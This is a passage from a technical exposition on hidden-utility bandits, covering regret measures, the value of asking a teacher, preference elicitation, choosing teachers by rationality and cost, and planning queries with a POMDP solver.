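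*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) explains the difference between cumulative and simple regret with two kinds of trial. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every patient who gets the wrong treatment matters, so cumulative regret is the right measure. A cosmetics company testing face creams cares only about the cream it eventually sells, so it should use simple regret.

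They also prove that the two goals conflict in an ordinary bandit with at least three arms. If an algorithm guarantees cumulative regret of order ε(n) after n pulls, then for some ordering of the arms its expected simple regret is at least

(g/2) exp(−D ε(n)),

where g is the smallest shortfall of any inferior arm and D is a constant. For UCB, ε(n) is ln n, so simple regret can fall no faster than a power of n. Pulling every arm equally often makes it fall exponentially, though UCB can still do better when n is small or moderate.

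The conflict appears in the paper-recommendation problem, where ICLR is worth 6.6 a day and ICML 5.6. Suppose three recommenders run for 1,000 days with a discount factor of 0.99. Two of them ask questions, and both conclude that ICLR is best.

| Recommender | Discounted earnings | Cumulative regret | Simple regret | Knowledge of the utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks, always recommends ICML | 560 | 1,000 | 1.0 | None |
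| Asks for 10 days, then recommends ICLR | 597 | 66 | 0 | Rough |
| Asks for 300 days, then recommends ICLR | 32 | 1,980 | 0 | Good |

The third recommender has learned the most and names the right conference, but its discounted earnings are less than 6% of those of the first, which is wrong every day. Over 10,000 days, the third would have the lower cumulative regret, 1,980 against 10,000 for the first, but the discounted earnings of both would hardly change.

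Freedman and colleagues found a similar conflict in their simulated COVID-19 vaccine trial, which aimed both to identify the best vaccine and to limit infections during the trial. An agent that vaccinated patients at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more than their planner, but it never learned which vaccine was best.

The size of a utility error can also be a misleading guide to its effect on decisions. If Application papers were worth 6.4, an estimate of 6.3 would make the recommender choose ICML when ICLR was slightly better. If they were worth 8, it would still correctly choose ICLR with an estimate of 18. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that can question a human operator, therefore counts a hidden fact as relevant only if not knowing it causes regret. It pairs each relevant fact with a "twin" that looks just as important but makes no difference.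 An agent that learns both equally often is probably not identifying which facts affect its decision.

### Why regret against the best arm is a poor yardstick

Suppose an agent knows which fruit each machine dispenses, but not which fruit is worth 8 and which 2. With γ = 0.99, an agent that also knew the utilities would earn 8/(1 − 0.99) = 800. If the taste-tester is never wrong, the best plan for the ignorant agent is to ask on the first turn and then use the better machine, which earns 792. This plan has a regret of 8 even though no other plan could do better.

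If the taste-tester answered at random, the agent's best plan would be never to ask, which would give an expected utility of 500 and a regret of 300. The same regret would be a serious failure if the taste-tester were perfect, because the agent could have avoided 292 of it by asking one question.

Regret ranks agents correctly if it uses the same discounting as their earnings, because it then equals a fixed number minus those earnings. But it doesn't measure how much of the loss was avoidable. Measuring that requires comparing the agent's results with those of the best plan available to an agent that starts with the same information, as Freedman and colleagues recommend. That plan is usually too hard to compute, so their tests compare their planner with simpler algorithms.

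### What one answer is worth

Assume that the agent already knows what each arm produces and will ask at most one question. Let V be the expected utility of the arm that looks best now. Let V′ be the expected utility of the arm the agent will choose after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers. V′ can't be lower than V, because the agent can always ignore the answer.

If the agent never asks, it earns V/(1 − γ). If it asks now, it pays the fee f, earns nothing else this turn, and then earns V′ on every later turn, for a total of γV′/(1 − γ) − f. Asking is therefore better when

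γ(V′ − V)/(1 − γ) > V + f.

The left side is the *value of information*, the total expected improvement in later choices. The right side is what the agent gives up by asking, namely the fee and the utility it could have earned that turn.

In the fruit example, an agent that is equally unsure which fruit is better has V = 5. After one perfect answer, V′ = 8. With no fee, the condition for asking becomes 3γ/(1 − γ) > 5, or γ > 5/8. At γ = 0.5, the agent earns a total of 8 if it asks and 10 if it doesn't. At γ = 0.99, it earns 792 if it asks and 500 if it doesn't. If the taste-tester is right only 95.3% of the time, V′ falls to 7.72 and γ must exceed 0.648 for asking to be worthwhile.

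The condition is harder to meet in the paper example. Suppose the recommender knows each conference's mix of papers and the values of Benchmark and Theory papers, but thinks Application papers are equally likely to be worth 8 or 6. Their expected value is 7, so ICLR is worth an expected 5.8 a day and ICML 5.4. The recommender would choose ICLR without asking and earn an expected 580 at γ = 0.99.

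If the recommender knew the answer, it would choose ICLR and earn 6.6 a day when Application papers are worth 8, and choose ICML and earn 5.2 a day when they are worth 6. The average is 5.9, which is 0.1 more than without the answer. Over all later days that adds 0.1 × 99 = 9.9. Asking uses a turn that would have earned 5.8, so one perfect answer gains 4.1. If getting the same information took two turns, the recommender would earn 0.99² × 590 = 578.3, which is 1.7 less than if it had never asked.

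No HUB teacher could give this perfect answer, because they compare only single outputs, and Application papers are better than Benchmark papers in both cases. The recommender would need to ask a different kind of question, such as whether the student would prefer a Benchmark paper or a gamble with a 70% chance of an Application paper and a 30% chance of a Theory paper. The Benchmark paper is worth 5, while the gamble is worth 5.9 if Application papers are worth 8 and 4.5 if they are worth 6.

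An answer from a professor with β = 1, who compares Application and Benchmark papers directly, is worth much less. The recommender would switch to ICML only if the professor preferred the Benchmark paper, and even then ICML would look better by only 0.02 a day. The answer is worth about 0.3, while asking gives up 5.8. Asking again wouldn't help, because even if the second answer settled the matter, the recommender would have used two turns.

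So with this belief and discount factor, the recommender should never question the professor, partly because it already knows so much. If it didn't know which type of paper was best, V′ − V could be much larger and a question could easily be worth a turn. A higher discount factor also makes questions more worthwhile. At γ = 0.999, it would be worth using up to 17 turns to learn whether Application papers are worth 8 or 6.

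*Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents that carry out tasks on the web for the same user over a long period. An agent only has to ask once whether the user prefers an aisle seat, and it can use the answer for every later flight.

An agent that already knows what the arms produce has no reason to delay a worthwhile question, because pulling an arm would teach it nothing. Krueger and colleagues make a similar argument for their bandit, where each observation carries a penalty and the best strategy is to make all of them at the start. A HUB agent may have a reason to wait, because its early pulls show what the arms produce. If it learned that both machines always dispense apples, for example, it would not need to ask which fruit is better.

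### The fee and the lost turn

The fee for a question stays the same, but the utility lost by not pulling an arm that turn grows as the agent finds better arms. In the fruit example at γ = 0.99, a perfect answer would still be worth asking for at any fee below 292. In the paper example, the limit is 4.1.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that random vaccination earned more in the vaccine trial because it avoided high testing costs. Most of the loss from testing comes from using up a turn. The most expensive test has a listed fee of 0.31, while vaccinating a patient at random in that turn would earn an expected 6.08, so the fee is only about 5% of the total loss. They say they multiplied dollar prices by 0.05 to get the fees, but the listed fees match a factor of 0.005. Even with the larger factor, the fee would be 3.1, about half the value of the lost turn.

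In some related problems, the fee is the only cost. The agent in Krueger and colleagues' bandit still earns the arm's reward when it pays to see it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a similar rule for language-model agents that can question a user before making one final decision. The agent asks the question with the highest value of

V′ − V − c,

where c is the cost to the user, and makes its decision when no question has a positive value. In tests that included guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses and recommending flights, this rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

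Information gain, which measures how much an answer should reduce uncertainty, leaves out both parts of the cost, as well as the answer's effect on later choices. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that compares the value of asking with the value of acting immediately. On a household-planning test with simulated users, it satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

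Their assistant can also learn from its mistakes. If users can easily correct an action, the assistant often does better to act first and let them object. A HUB agent can't do this, because no teacher responds when it pulls an arm.

### Earlier work on eliciting preferences

Much of this theory long predates the HUB. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) treat a person's utility function as unknown and start with a probability distribution over it, based on other people's answers. Their program repeatedly asks the question with the highest value of information and updates the distribution by Bayes' rule.

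Its questions are *standard gambles*, like the one about Benchmark papers above, in which the person chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The program stops when its expected loss from not knowing the true utilities falls below a fixed threshold. In the paper example this loss is 0.1 a day, the difference between 5.9 and 5.8. A fixed threshold would give the same decision however long the recommender expected to run, whereas a HUB agent weighs the loss against what it gives up by spending a turn on a question.

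Chajewska, Koller and Parr tested the program on prenatal testing decisions with 108 possible outcomes, using utility functions that an earlier study had collected from 51 pregnant women. With the looser of two thresholds, the program needed on average 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and lost 0.01 to 0.04 on a utility scale from 0 to 1. With the stricter threshold, it needed 5.9 to 9.0 questions and lost 0.001 to 0.015.

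The program looks only one question ahead. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) shows how this can go wrong. Six ordinary outcomes are arranged in a circle, and the user likes one neighbouring pair, but the system doesn't know which. Each liked outcome is worth about 0.95 and each of the other four about 0.05. For every neighbouring pair, one decision gives an even chance of either outcome. A seventh decision guarantees a safe outcome worth about 0.75.

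If the system asks nothing, the safe decision is best. Suppose it asks whether the user likes one particular outcome, and the user says yes. Two pairs are still possible, and choosing either would be worth 0.725 on average, so the safe decision is still best. It is also best if the user says no. A system that looks only one question ahead therefore gives every question a value of zero and never asks any.

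But if the teacher's answers were free of errors, the agent could identify the right pair with two or three questions and raise its expected utility from 0.75 to 0.95. Each question subtracts 0.02, so the whole sequence would subtract about 0.05 on average.

The same thing can happen in the paper example at γ = 0.999. Asking the professor with β = 1 for one answer gains 3.2 in expected utility and gives up 5.8. Asking for five answers about Application and Benchmark papers gains 30.3 and gives up 28.9, provided the recommender switches to ICML when at least two of the answers favour the Benchmark paper. Krueger and colleagues explain that a greedy agent stops observing too soon because one more observation usually doesn't change which arm looks best. Their rule estimates how many observations it would take to change which arm looks best, and compares the total reward given up to make them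 with the expected regret of committing now.

Boutilier's solution is to plan the whole sequence as a POMDP whose hidden state is the utility function. The best value the system can achieve from belief P is

W(P) = max { max_d EU(d, P), max_q [ −c(q) + γ Σ_r Pr(r | q, P) W(P_r) ] },

where EU(d, P) is the expected utility of decision d, c(q) is the cost of question q, and P_r is the belief after answer r. The system either makes the best decision now or asks the best question and continues from its new belief.

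A HUB with known arms fits Boutilier's general model, which already contains hidden utilities, fallible answers, Bayesian beliefs, query costs and discounting. In that model, making a decision ends the process, while a HUB agent keeps pulling arms. But if the agent already knows what the arms produce, we can treat choosing one for good as a final decision worth V/(1 − γ). Asking a different teacher can count as asking a different question, with its own cost and error rate.

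The HUB differs in that the agent must also learn what the arms produce and earns utility while it learns. Freedman and colleagues describe teacher selection as a new problem, but they cite neither of these earlier papers.

### Zero point and scale

Adding a constant k to every utility leaves the best arm unchanged and has no effect on a teacher's answers. It also leaves the value of information unchanged, because V and V′ both rise by k. But the lost turn becomes more expensive, so the condition for asking becomes

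γ(V′ − V)/(1 − γ) > V + k + f.

In the fruit example, the discount factor now has to exceed (5 + k)/(8 + k). If the fruits are worth 108 and 102 instead of 8 and 2, this minimum rises from 0.625 to 0.972. In the paper example, the net gain from one perfect answer falls from 4.1 to 4.1 − k, so adding 5 to every relevance score turns the gain into a loss of 0.9.

A negative constant can make the agent keep asking forever. This would happen if the fruits were worth −2 and −8 and the taste-tester charged nothing, because the agent eats no fruit on a turn it spends asking.

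Adding k to every utility has the same effect on the choice between asking and pulling as adding k to the query fee. A utility of zero is therefore the value of a turn spent on a free question. For the paper recommender, someone has to decide how a day without a paper compares with a day with a Theory paper, because comparisons between types of paper don't provide that information.

The zero point doesn't matter in the rule Dong and colleagues use, because k cancels out of V′ − V − c. It also cancels in Krueger and colleagues' bandit, where the agent pulls an arm on every turn. It matters in a HUB because the agent gets no utility from an arm on a turn it spends asking. It matters in Boutilier's model because each question delays the final decision, whose value is discounted over time.

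Scale affects the decision to ask only when there is a fee. In the paper example, a perfect answer justifies a fee of 3, but it would not if all the relevance scores were half as large, because the answer would gain only 2.05 before the fee.

Scale can even affect the choice of arm if it differs between the utility functions the agent considers possible. Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, warns that averaging over possible utility functions can lead to different decisions depending on how the functions represent the same preferences. For example, suppose the recommender assigns a 20% chance to Application papers being worth 8 and an 80% chance to their being worth 6. ICLR is better than ICML by 1.0 in the first case and worse by 0.2 in the second, so on average it is better by 0.04.

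Now suppose we rescale each case separately, so that the best type of paper is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. The differences become 0.143 and 0.04, and ICML is better on average by 0.003. Rescaling doesn't change the preferences within each case, including preferences between gambles, but it changes which conference the recommender chooses.

A HUB agent takes its zero point and scale from the utility functions its designer includes in the initial belief, along with the limits u_min and u_max. The designer has to express the query fees in the same units and choose each teacher's β to match. In the 2002 paper, Boutilier suggests that readers worried about averaging over different utility functions can treat utility as money, which would give the functions a common unit.

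## Choosing which teacher to ask

Once an agent in a hidden-utility bandit (HUB) has decided to use a turn to ask a question, it has to choose a teacher. The most reliable teacher is the best choice when the agent only needs to know which of two outputs is better. If it needs to know how much better, a teacher who answers correctly about 92% of the time is often more useful, because the agent can estimate the size of the utility gap from the rate of mistakes.

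### How much one answer reveals

A teacher picks the better of two outputs with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)). If the gap Δ grows by a small amount d, p grows by about βp(1 − p)d. A single answer also varies by chance, with variance p(1 − p). Squaring the slope and dividing by the variance gives the *Fisher information*, a standard measure of how much one observation reveals about an unknown number:

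I = [βp(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = β²p(1 − p).

After n answers, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(nI).

Raising β makes the teacher's answers more sensitive to the gap, which the factor β² reflects, but it also makes mistakes rarer, which reduces p(1 − p). Setting x = βΔ gives I = x²p(1 − p)/Δ². For a given gap, this is largest when x tanh(x/2) = 2, or x ≈ 2.4, where p ≈ 0.917. The best teacher therefore has β ≈ 2.4 for measuring a gap of 1, 0.8 for a gap of 3 and 0.34 for a gap of 7.

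The table shows how many answers it takes to estimate a gap of 3 with a standard error of 1.

| Rationality β | Accuracy of one answer | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.75% | About 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 57.4% | About 410 |
| 0.8 | 91.7% | 21 |
| 1 | 95.3% | 22 |
| 2 | 99.8% | About 100 |
| 4 | 99.9994% | About 10,000 |
| 50 | Nearly 100% | More than 10^61 |

The smaller numbers are rough, because a teacher with β = 1 makes only one mistake in 22 answers on average, and about a third of the time makes none. If it makes none, the answers alone would put no upper limit on the gap, and the agent would have to rely on its initial belief.

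By this formula, Freedman and colleagues are right that Professor 2 (β = 0.01) can be more informative than Professor 3 (β = 50), at least about the size of any gap above about 0.37. But even if the recommender used all 1,000 turns of a published test run to ask Professor 2 about one pair, its estimate of the gap would have a standard error of 6.3, and the relevance scores differ by at most 7. Professor 3 can settle the order of the pair with one answer, after which neither professor is worth asking about it.

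### Choosing the teacher with the lowest expected error

Fisher information describes small changes around a particular gap, so it is most useful when the agent already roughly knows the answer. Early on, the agent may not even know which output is better. Barnett and colleagues handle both situations with an algorithm that uses the agent's whole belief.

They describe each output i by a list of features φ_i and assume that its utility is a weighted sum of them:

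U(i) = w · φ_i.

If a restaurant scores 8 for cleanliness, 1 for vegan food and 3 for spiciness, and the weights are 2, 5 and −1, its utility is 16 + 5 − 3 = 18. The learner knows the features and has to learn the weights w. Outputs without features can each have their own weight, as in a HUB.

After each answer, the learner updates its belief about w by Bayes' rule, as a HUB agent does with its belief about the utilities.

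Barnett and colleagues measure the error of a belief Q in two ways. Mean squared error is the average of |w − w_true|² over the weights that Q considers possible. Log loss is −ln Q(w_true), which is low when the belief gives the true weights a high probability. The learner doesn't know the true weights, so it averages each measure over its current belief. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Draw two outputs at random.
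2. For each teacher, work out what the belief would become after each possible answer, and average the errors of the two resulting beliefs according to how likely each answer is.
3. Ask the teacher with the lowest expected error, and update the belief with the answer.
4. Stop if the entropy of the belief, a measure of its overall uncertainty, has fallen below a threshold.

With log loss, the expected error is the expected entropy of the new belief, so the learner picks the teacher whose answer it expects to be most informative. Barnett and colleagues reject another common measure, the volume of possibilities an answer rules out, because it favours teachers with high β even when their answers don't make the belief more accurate.

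Unlike a HUB agent, the learner sees the pair before it chooses the teacher.

### Why less reliable teachers become more useful

Suppose the paper recommender assigns equal probability to gaps of −3, −1, 1 and 3 between Application and Benchmark papers. The recommender's expected squared error is 10. One answer from Professor 3 could rule out either the two negative gaps or the two positive ones. If the positive gaps remain, the expected squared error falls to 2. The table shows the expected error after one answer in each situation.

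| Teacher asked | Gap may be −3, −1, 1 or 3 (error before asking: 10) | Gap may be 1 or 3 (error before asking: 2) |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.01 | 9.999 | 1.99995 |
| β = 1 | 4.95 | 1.82 |
| β = 50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The algorithm would ask the teacher with β = 50 first and the one with β = 1 next. Barnett and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated the best β for normally distributed beliefs. A higher β was better when the belief was centred on zero, so either output might be better, and tended to be better when the belief was broad. A lower β was better when the belief was narrow and clearly favoured one output.

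The convergence theorem requires every β to be positive and finite. It would also hold for a learner that chose among suitable teachers at random, so it doesn't show that choosing them by expected error is faster.

Barnett and colleagues tested this in a simulation of restaurant recommendations with three weights, each between −10 and 10, and 21 teachers with β values evenly spaced from 0 to 4. The learner asked 100 questions about random pairs of restaurants, and they repeated the test 100 times with new true weights. They compared their algorithm with always asking the most rational teacher, asking a random teacher, and always asking the teacher with β = 1. Both versions of the algorithm gave the learner more accurate beliefs than any of these rules did, and each version did best on the error measure it was minimising. The β of the chosen teacher fell over the 100 questions, as the learner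 moved from finding out which restaurants were better to finding out by how much.

The setup favoured less rational teachers. With weights this large, the typical gap between two random restaurants is about 30, and the ideal β for that gap is 0.08. Even the teacher with β = 0.2 would be right 99.75% of the time at that gap, so most of the 21 teachers were close to perfect on a typical pair.

The accuracy of the weights is also an imperfect measure of success. Halving every weight would not change which restaurant is best. It would not change a perfect teacher's answers either, so the learner can find the overall scale only from teachers' mistakes. Some of the algorithm's advantage may therefore come from learning a scale that has no effect on recommendations. Barnett and colleagues did not measure how good the recommendations were.

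### Choosing the question and the teacher together

Liu and colleagues use the same formula in their dual active learning method, which chooses both the comparison and the person who will answer it. The method scores each pair of question and teacher by multiplying β²p(1 − p) by a measure of how uncertain the current estimate is about that comparison. For a fixed question, only β²p(1 − p) depends on the teacher, and they use this to prove that the most rational teacher is not necessarily the most informative.

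In their main simulation, 20 teachers had β values drawn at random between 0 and 2, and the learner asked 1,000 questions. The average error in the estimated weights was 3.30 when both questions and teachers were random. Choosing only the teachers reduced the error to 2.16, choosing only the questions to 1.48, and choosing both to 1.25. In this test, choosing questions helped more than choosing teachers, but a learner in the HUB can't choose its questions because the query profile is random.

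However, the simulation provides little evidence about the value of less rational teachers. Its typical utility gap is only about 0.25, for which the most informative β is about 10. Since no teacher had a β above 2, the most rational teacher was almost always the most informative. Liu and colleagues did not include a learner that always asked the most rational teacher, but it would probably have made nearly the same choices as theirs.

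They also tested the method on PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of language-model responses. They sorted the people into 14 groups and the prompts into 22 topics, then estimated a β for each group on each topic. After learning from 5,000 comparisons, each reward model picked the best of two to four responses to a prompt. With batches of 50 comparisons, the picked responses had an average human score of 69.7 when the method chose both the teachers and the comparisons, 69.3 when it chose only the teachers, and 68.7 when it chose neither. With batches of 100, choosing only the teachers scored 69.1, slightly below the 69.3 from choosing at random.

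### When to ask the expert

In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) test the simpler rule of always asking the teacher with the highest β. Their teachers are specialists, so β depends on the question as well as the teacher. Each teacher is most reliable on comparisons near the centre of their own area, and some comparisons fall outside everyone's expertise.

They added this rule to PEBBLE, an RLHF algorithm from 2021, and trained it on two simulated control tasks with four artificial teachers. In the task of making a two-legged figure walk, the final reward rose from 259 with randomly chosen teachers to 890 with the most expert teacher for each question. In balancing a pole on a cart, it rose from 396 to 756. Each figure is an average of only five runs. The improvement in walking is far larger than the variation between runs, but the pole-balancing results varied so much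 that the difference could be due to chance.

There are several situations in which this rule is right:

- **Every teacher is fairly unreliable.** β²p(1 − p) rises with β until the teacher is right about 92% of the time. If even the best teacher is less accurate than that on the pair in question, the best teacher is also the most informative.
- **Only the order matters.** One reliable answer is enough in the fruit example, where each machine dispenses one kind of fruit.
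- **The learner ignores differences in reliability.** PEBBLE treats every answer as equally trustworthy, so it can't correct for a careless teacher's mistakes.
- **Mistakes have nothing to do with the gap.** A teacher who sometimes answers without looking gives no extra information by doing so.

*How Humans Help LLMs* models the last case. In *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), an annotator considers a comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. The chance of picking the better output is P = ηp + (1 − η)/2, and the information in one answer is

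η²β²p²(1 − p)² / [P(1 − P)].

As η rises, the numerator of this fraction grows and the denominator shrinks, so a more attentive teacher is always more informative. For a gap of 3 and β = 1, estimating the gap with a standard error of 1 takes 22 answers from a teacher who always pays attention and 51 from one who pays attention 90% of the time. An agent therefore needs to know why a teacher makes mistakes as well as how often.

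The vaccine problem of Freedman and colleagues shows how much the right choice of teacher depends on what the agent needs to learn. The teachers, in order of increasing β, are a symptom survey, an antigen test and an RT-PCR test. The outputs are patients with no symptoms, a cough or a fever. The table shows how many answers the agent needs from each teacher to estimate a gap with a standard error of 1, using the published values of β.

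| Patients compared | Utility gap | Survey | Antigen test | RT-PCR test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough and fever | 2.5 | 38 | 17 | 89 |
| No symptoms and cough | 5 | 63 | 423 | About 51,000 |
| No symptoms and fever | 7.5 | 131 | About 11,000 | About 29 million |

The agent doesn't need to measure the gaps to choose a vaccine. Vaccine A leads to more patients without symptoms than the alternatives, and to fewer with a fever, so it is the best vaccine however large the gaps are. Once the agent knows how often each vaccine leads to each symptom, it needs only the order of the three outcomes. The RT-PCR test gives that order most reliably, even though it is the worst choice for measuring any of the gaps and the survey is the best choice for two of them.

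Daniels-Koch and Freedman point out that their rule isn't feasible with real people, because nobody can directly observe how expert a person is on a particular question. Choosing people for their expertise also assumes that there is a correct answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that annotators should be chosen for their knowledge when their judgements serve as evidence, and distinguishes this from cases where they have the authority to decide. In a HUB, every answer is evidence, because all the teachers share one utility function.

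### Reliability and price

When teachers cost different amounts, a natural rule is to compare the information each provides per unit of cost. In a HUB, the cost of a question is the fee plus the utility that the turn would otherwise have earned. Suppose the recommender could earn 6.6 a day from ICLR, and wants to estimate a gap of 3 with a standard error of 1. Asking a free professor with β = 0.1 would take about 410 days and give up 2,700 of utility. Asking a professor with β = 1 would take 22 days, and would cost less in total at any fee below about 115 a question. If fees were the only cost, as they nearly are for a company buying annotations, the free professor would always cost less.

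Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, solve a related problem exactly. They want to estimate the average rating that an expensive "strong" rater, such as a person, would give to a set of AI outputs. A cheap "weak" rater, such as an AI model, rates every output, and the strong rater checks a random sample to correct the weak rater's bias. If the sampling rate is the same for every output, the best rate is

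√[ (c_w / c_s) × e / (v − e) ],

where c_w and c_s are the costs of one weak and one strong rating, e is the mean squared difference between the two raters, and v is the variance of the strong ratings. If the weak rater costs a hundredth as much and e is 20% of v, the strong rater should check 5% of the outputs. For the same budget, the squared error of the estimated average is then 71% lower than with the strong rater alone.

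If e exceeds v × c_s/(c_s + c_w), or 99% of v in this example, the weak rater isn't worth using. When the outputs vary in difficulty, it is better to use the strong rater more often where the weak rater is likely to be wrong. The best rate of using the strong rater is proportional to the square root of the weak rater's expected squared error on each output, up to a threshold above which the strong rater checks everything. Unlike a HUB teacher, the weak rater is useful here only because it costs less, and its mistakes reveal nothing about the strong rater's opinion.

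Practical systems often use simpler rules. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports a trial of an AI system whose conversations were to be labelled by other AI models. The rule, set in advance, was to use the cheapest model that was at least as reliable as people for each kind of label. No model was best at every label. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the reference labels far more than the other three models did on whether a message challenged the user (0.85, against 0.20 to 0.39), but agreed least on whether it contained an open question.

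*CropReward* (2026) uses cheap AI judges to decide how many people to ask. Five models vote on which of two crops of a photograph looks better. Two people then compare the pair if the vote was unanimous, four if there was one dissenting vote or a 3–1–1 split, and six if the models were more divided. Close comparisons therefore get more human answers, which they need for a reliable majority. People provide all the final labels for the 106,995 pairs.

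Other projects have people label only part of the data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that each human comparison cost between $0.10 and $0.70. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and an automatic process selected and corrected tens of millions more. Adding 12 million pairs without this checking barely improved the reward model. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) also spends a limited budget on human answers to selected comparisons and uses AI labels for the rest, but it measures how well the result serves people with different preferences. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) considers the choice between cheap judgements of which AI output is better and more expensive labels that give the true answer.

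Many of the general methods for choosing annotators come from classification, where the task is to sort examples into categories and there is no gap to measure. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) describes a 2011 rule that looks for an example the system is unsure about and an annotator with a low noise score on that example. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) notes that a common way to choose both together is to multiply the usefulness of the question by the performance of the annotator. For any question, that product is highest for the best performer. A HUB agent that chose this way would keep asking Professor 3 about Application and Benchmark papers long after the answers had stopped being informative.

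## Planning when to ask: the active teacher selection algorithm

Active teacher selection (ATS) chooses between arms and teachers by simulating what might happen after each choice. Freedman and colleagues rewrite the hidden-utility bandit (HUB) as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard kind of planning problem, and then use a general-purpose solver to pick each action.

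### Planning without seeing the state

A POMDP describes an agent acting in a world it can't fully observe. On every turn, the agent picks an action, receives a reward that depends on the action and the world's current state, and gets an observation that provides evidence about that state. The action may also change the state. For a doctor, the state might be a patient's illness, the actions might be tests and treatments, and the observations might be symptoms and test results.

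The agent can choose the best action from its belief about the current state, without remembering its whole history, as Lim, Becker and colleagues explain in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (2022). A complete plan is therefore a rule that gives an action for every possible belief. Such a plan is hard to find because there are infinitely many possible beliefs, even with only two states. *Bayesian Optimized Monte Carlo Planning* (2020) notes that solving POMDPs exactly is PSPACE-complete even over a limited number of turns. Most computer scientists believe that problems this hard have no efficient general algorithm.

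### The HUB as a POMDP

The table shows how each part of a POMDP corresponds to a HUB, using the paper recommender as an example.

| Part of the POMDP | In a HUB | In the paper example |
|---|---|---|
| State s | The utility function U and the arm distributions D | The relevance of each paper type and the mix at each conference |
| Actions | Pull arm k or query teacher m | Three conferences and three professors |
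| Change of state | None | None |
| Reward R(s, a) | Σ U(i) D_k(i) for a pull, −f_m for a query | 6.6 for ICLR, 0 for any professor |
| Observation | An output, or a pair of outputs and an answer | "Theory", or "Application over Benchmark" |
| Probability of the observation | D_k(i) for output i; Q(i, j) × Pr(i over j) for an answer | 0.8 for an Application paper from ICLR; about 1/3 for Professor 3 preferring Application to Benchmark |

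The reward for a pull is the arm's average utility, not the utility of the output from that pull. This leaves the expected total reward unchanged and makes the simulations less noisy.

Since the state never changes, the order of the observations doesn't matter. The belief depends only on how often each arm has produced each output and how often each teacher has given each answer, which makes 27 counts for the paper recommender.

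Suppose a machine dispenses apples either 75% or 25% of the time, and bananas otherwise. One fruit is worth 8 and the other 2. The agent knows neither the dispensing rate nor which fruit is worth more, and it starts with all four combinations equally likely. It pulls the machine once and sees an apple. It then asks a taste-tester with β = 0.5, who is right 95.3% of the time. The taste-tester picks the apple.

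| Value of an apple | Share of apples | Belief at the start | After the pull | After the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75% | 25% | 37.5% | 71.4% |
| 8 | 25% | 25% | 12.5% | 23.8% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% | 37.5% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 12.5% | 1.2% |

The pull raises the probability of the 75% share from 50% to 75%, and the query raises the probability that apples are better from 50% to 95.3%. Each leaves the other belief unchanged. The machine's expected utility starts at 5 and would still be 5 after either observation alone, but it is 5.68 after both. A planner that looks only one step ahead can therefore miss the benefit of combining a pull with a query.

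This separation can also save a lot of memory. Suppose each type of paper has ten possible relevance scores and each conference's mix varies in steps of 10%. There are then 1,000 utility functions and 66 possible mixes for each conference, which combine into about 287 million states. If the utilities and the mixes are independent in the agent's initial belief, they remain independent, and the agent can store 1,198 probabilities instead of one for each state.

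### One decision, step by step

ATS doesn't compute a plan for every belief. On each turn it plans only from the belief it currently holds, using a solver called POMCPOW, which Sunberg and Kochenderfer introduced in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (2017). POMCPOW builds a tree of possible futures in which each branch is a sequence of actions and observations. For the paper recommender, one simulation works like this:

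1. Draw a complete state from the belief, such as one in which Application papers are worth 8 and make up 80% of ICLR. The simulation treats this state as the truth.
2. Choose a conference or a professor. The solver tries each action at least once, then picks the one with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n), where Q is the action's average simulated return, n is how often the solver has tried it at this point in the tree, N is the total for all actions there, and c controls how much it explores.
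3. Generate an observation from the drawn state and follow the matching branch. If this action already has as many branches as the solver allows, use an existing branch instead.
4. Store the state on that branch with a weight equal to the probability of the observation in that state. If the branch already existed, draw one of the states stored there and return to step 2.
5. If the branch is new, estimate the value of all later turns with a *rollout*, which follows a simple fixed rule instead of searching.
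6. Add up the discounted rewards and update the averages along the path.

When its computing time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average at the start of the tree. It then observes the real result, updates its belief and plans again.

The formula in step 2 is a version of UCB, which a HUB agent can't use on real arms because it never sees their rewards. It can use UCB in a simulation because the drawn state includes the utilities. The simulated agent gains no unfair advantage from this, because the averages that guide its choices combine many different states. If Professor 1 answers, Application papers will be ahead in about the same share of the simulations with that answer as they were before it, so the answer won't help the agent choose a conference.

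The agent must also update its real belief between turns. One method is a weighted particle filter, which represents the belief as a sample of possible states, called particles. After each observation, it multiplies every particle's weight by the probability of that observation in that state. In the fruit example, seeing an apple multiplies each weight by 0.75 or 0.25, depending on the state. Freedman and colleagues describe ATS as using exact Bayesian updates over a list of discrete states, but they also say POMCPOW's particle filter makes larger problems manageable.

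Exact updates are safer than an ordinary particle filter in a HUB. The true state never changes, so the filter can't add a state that was missing from its original sample, and a thousand particles would cover almost none of the 287 million states above. Adding random noise to existing particles can help, as Silver and Veness suggest in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*.

### What POMCPOW adds to POMCP

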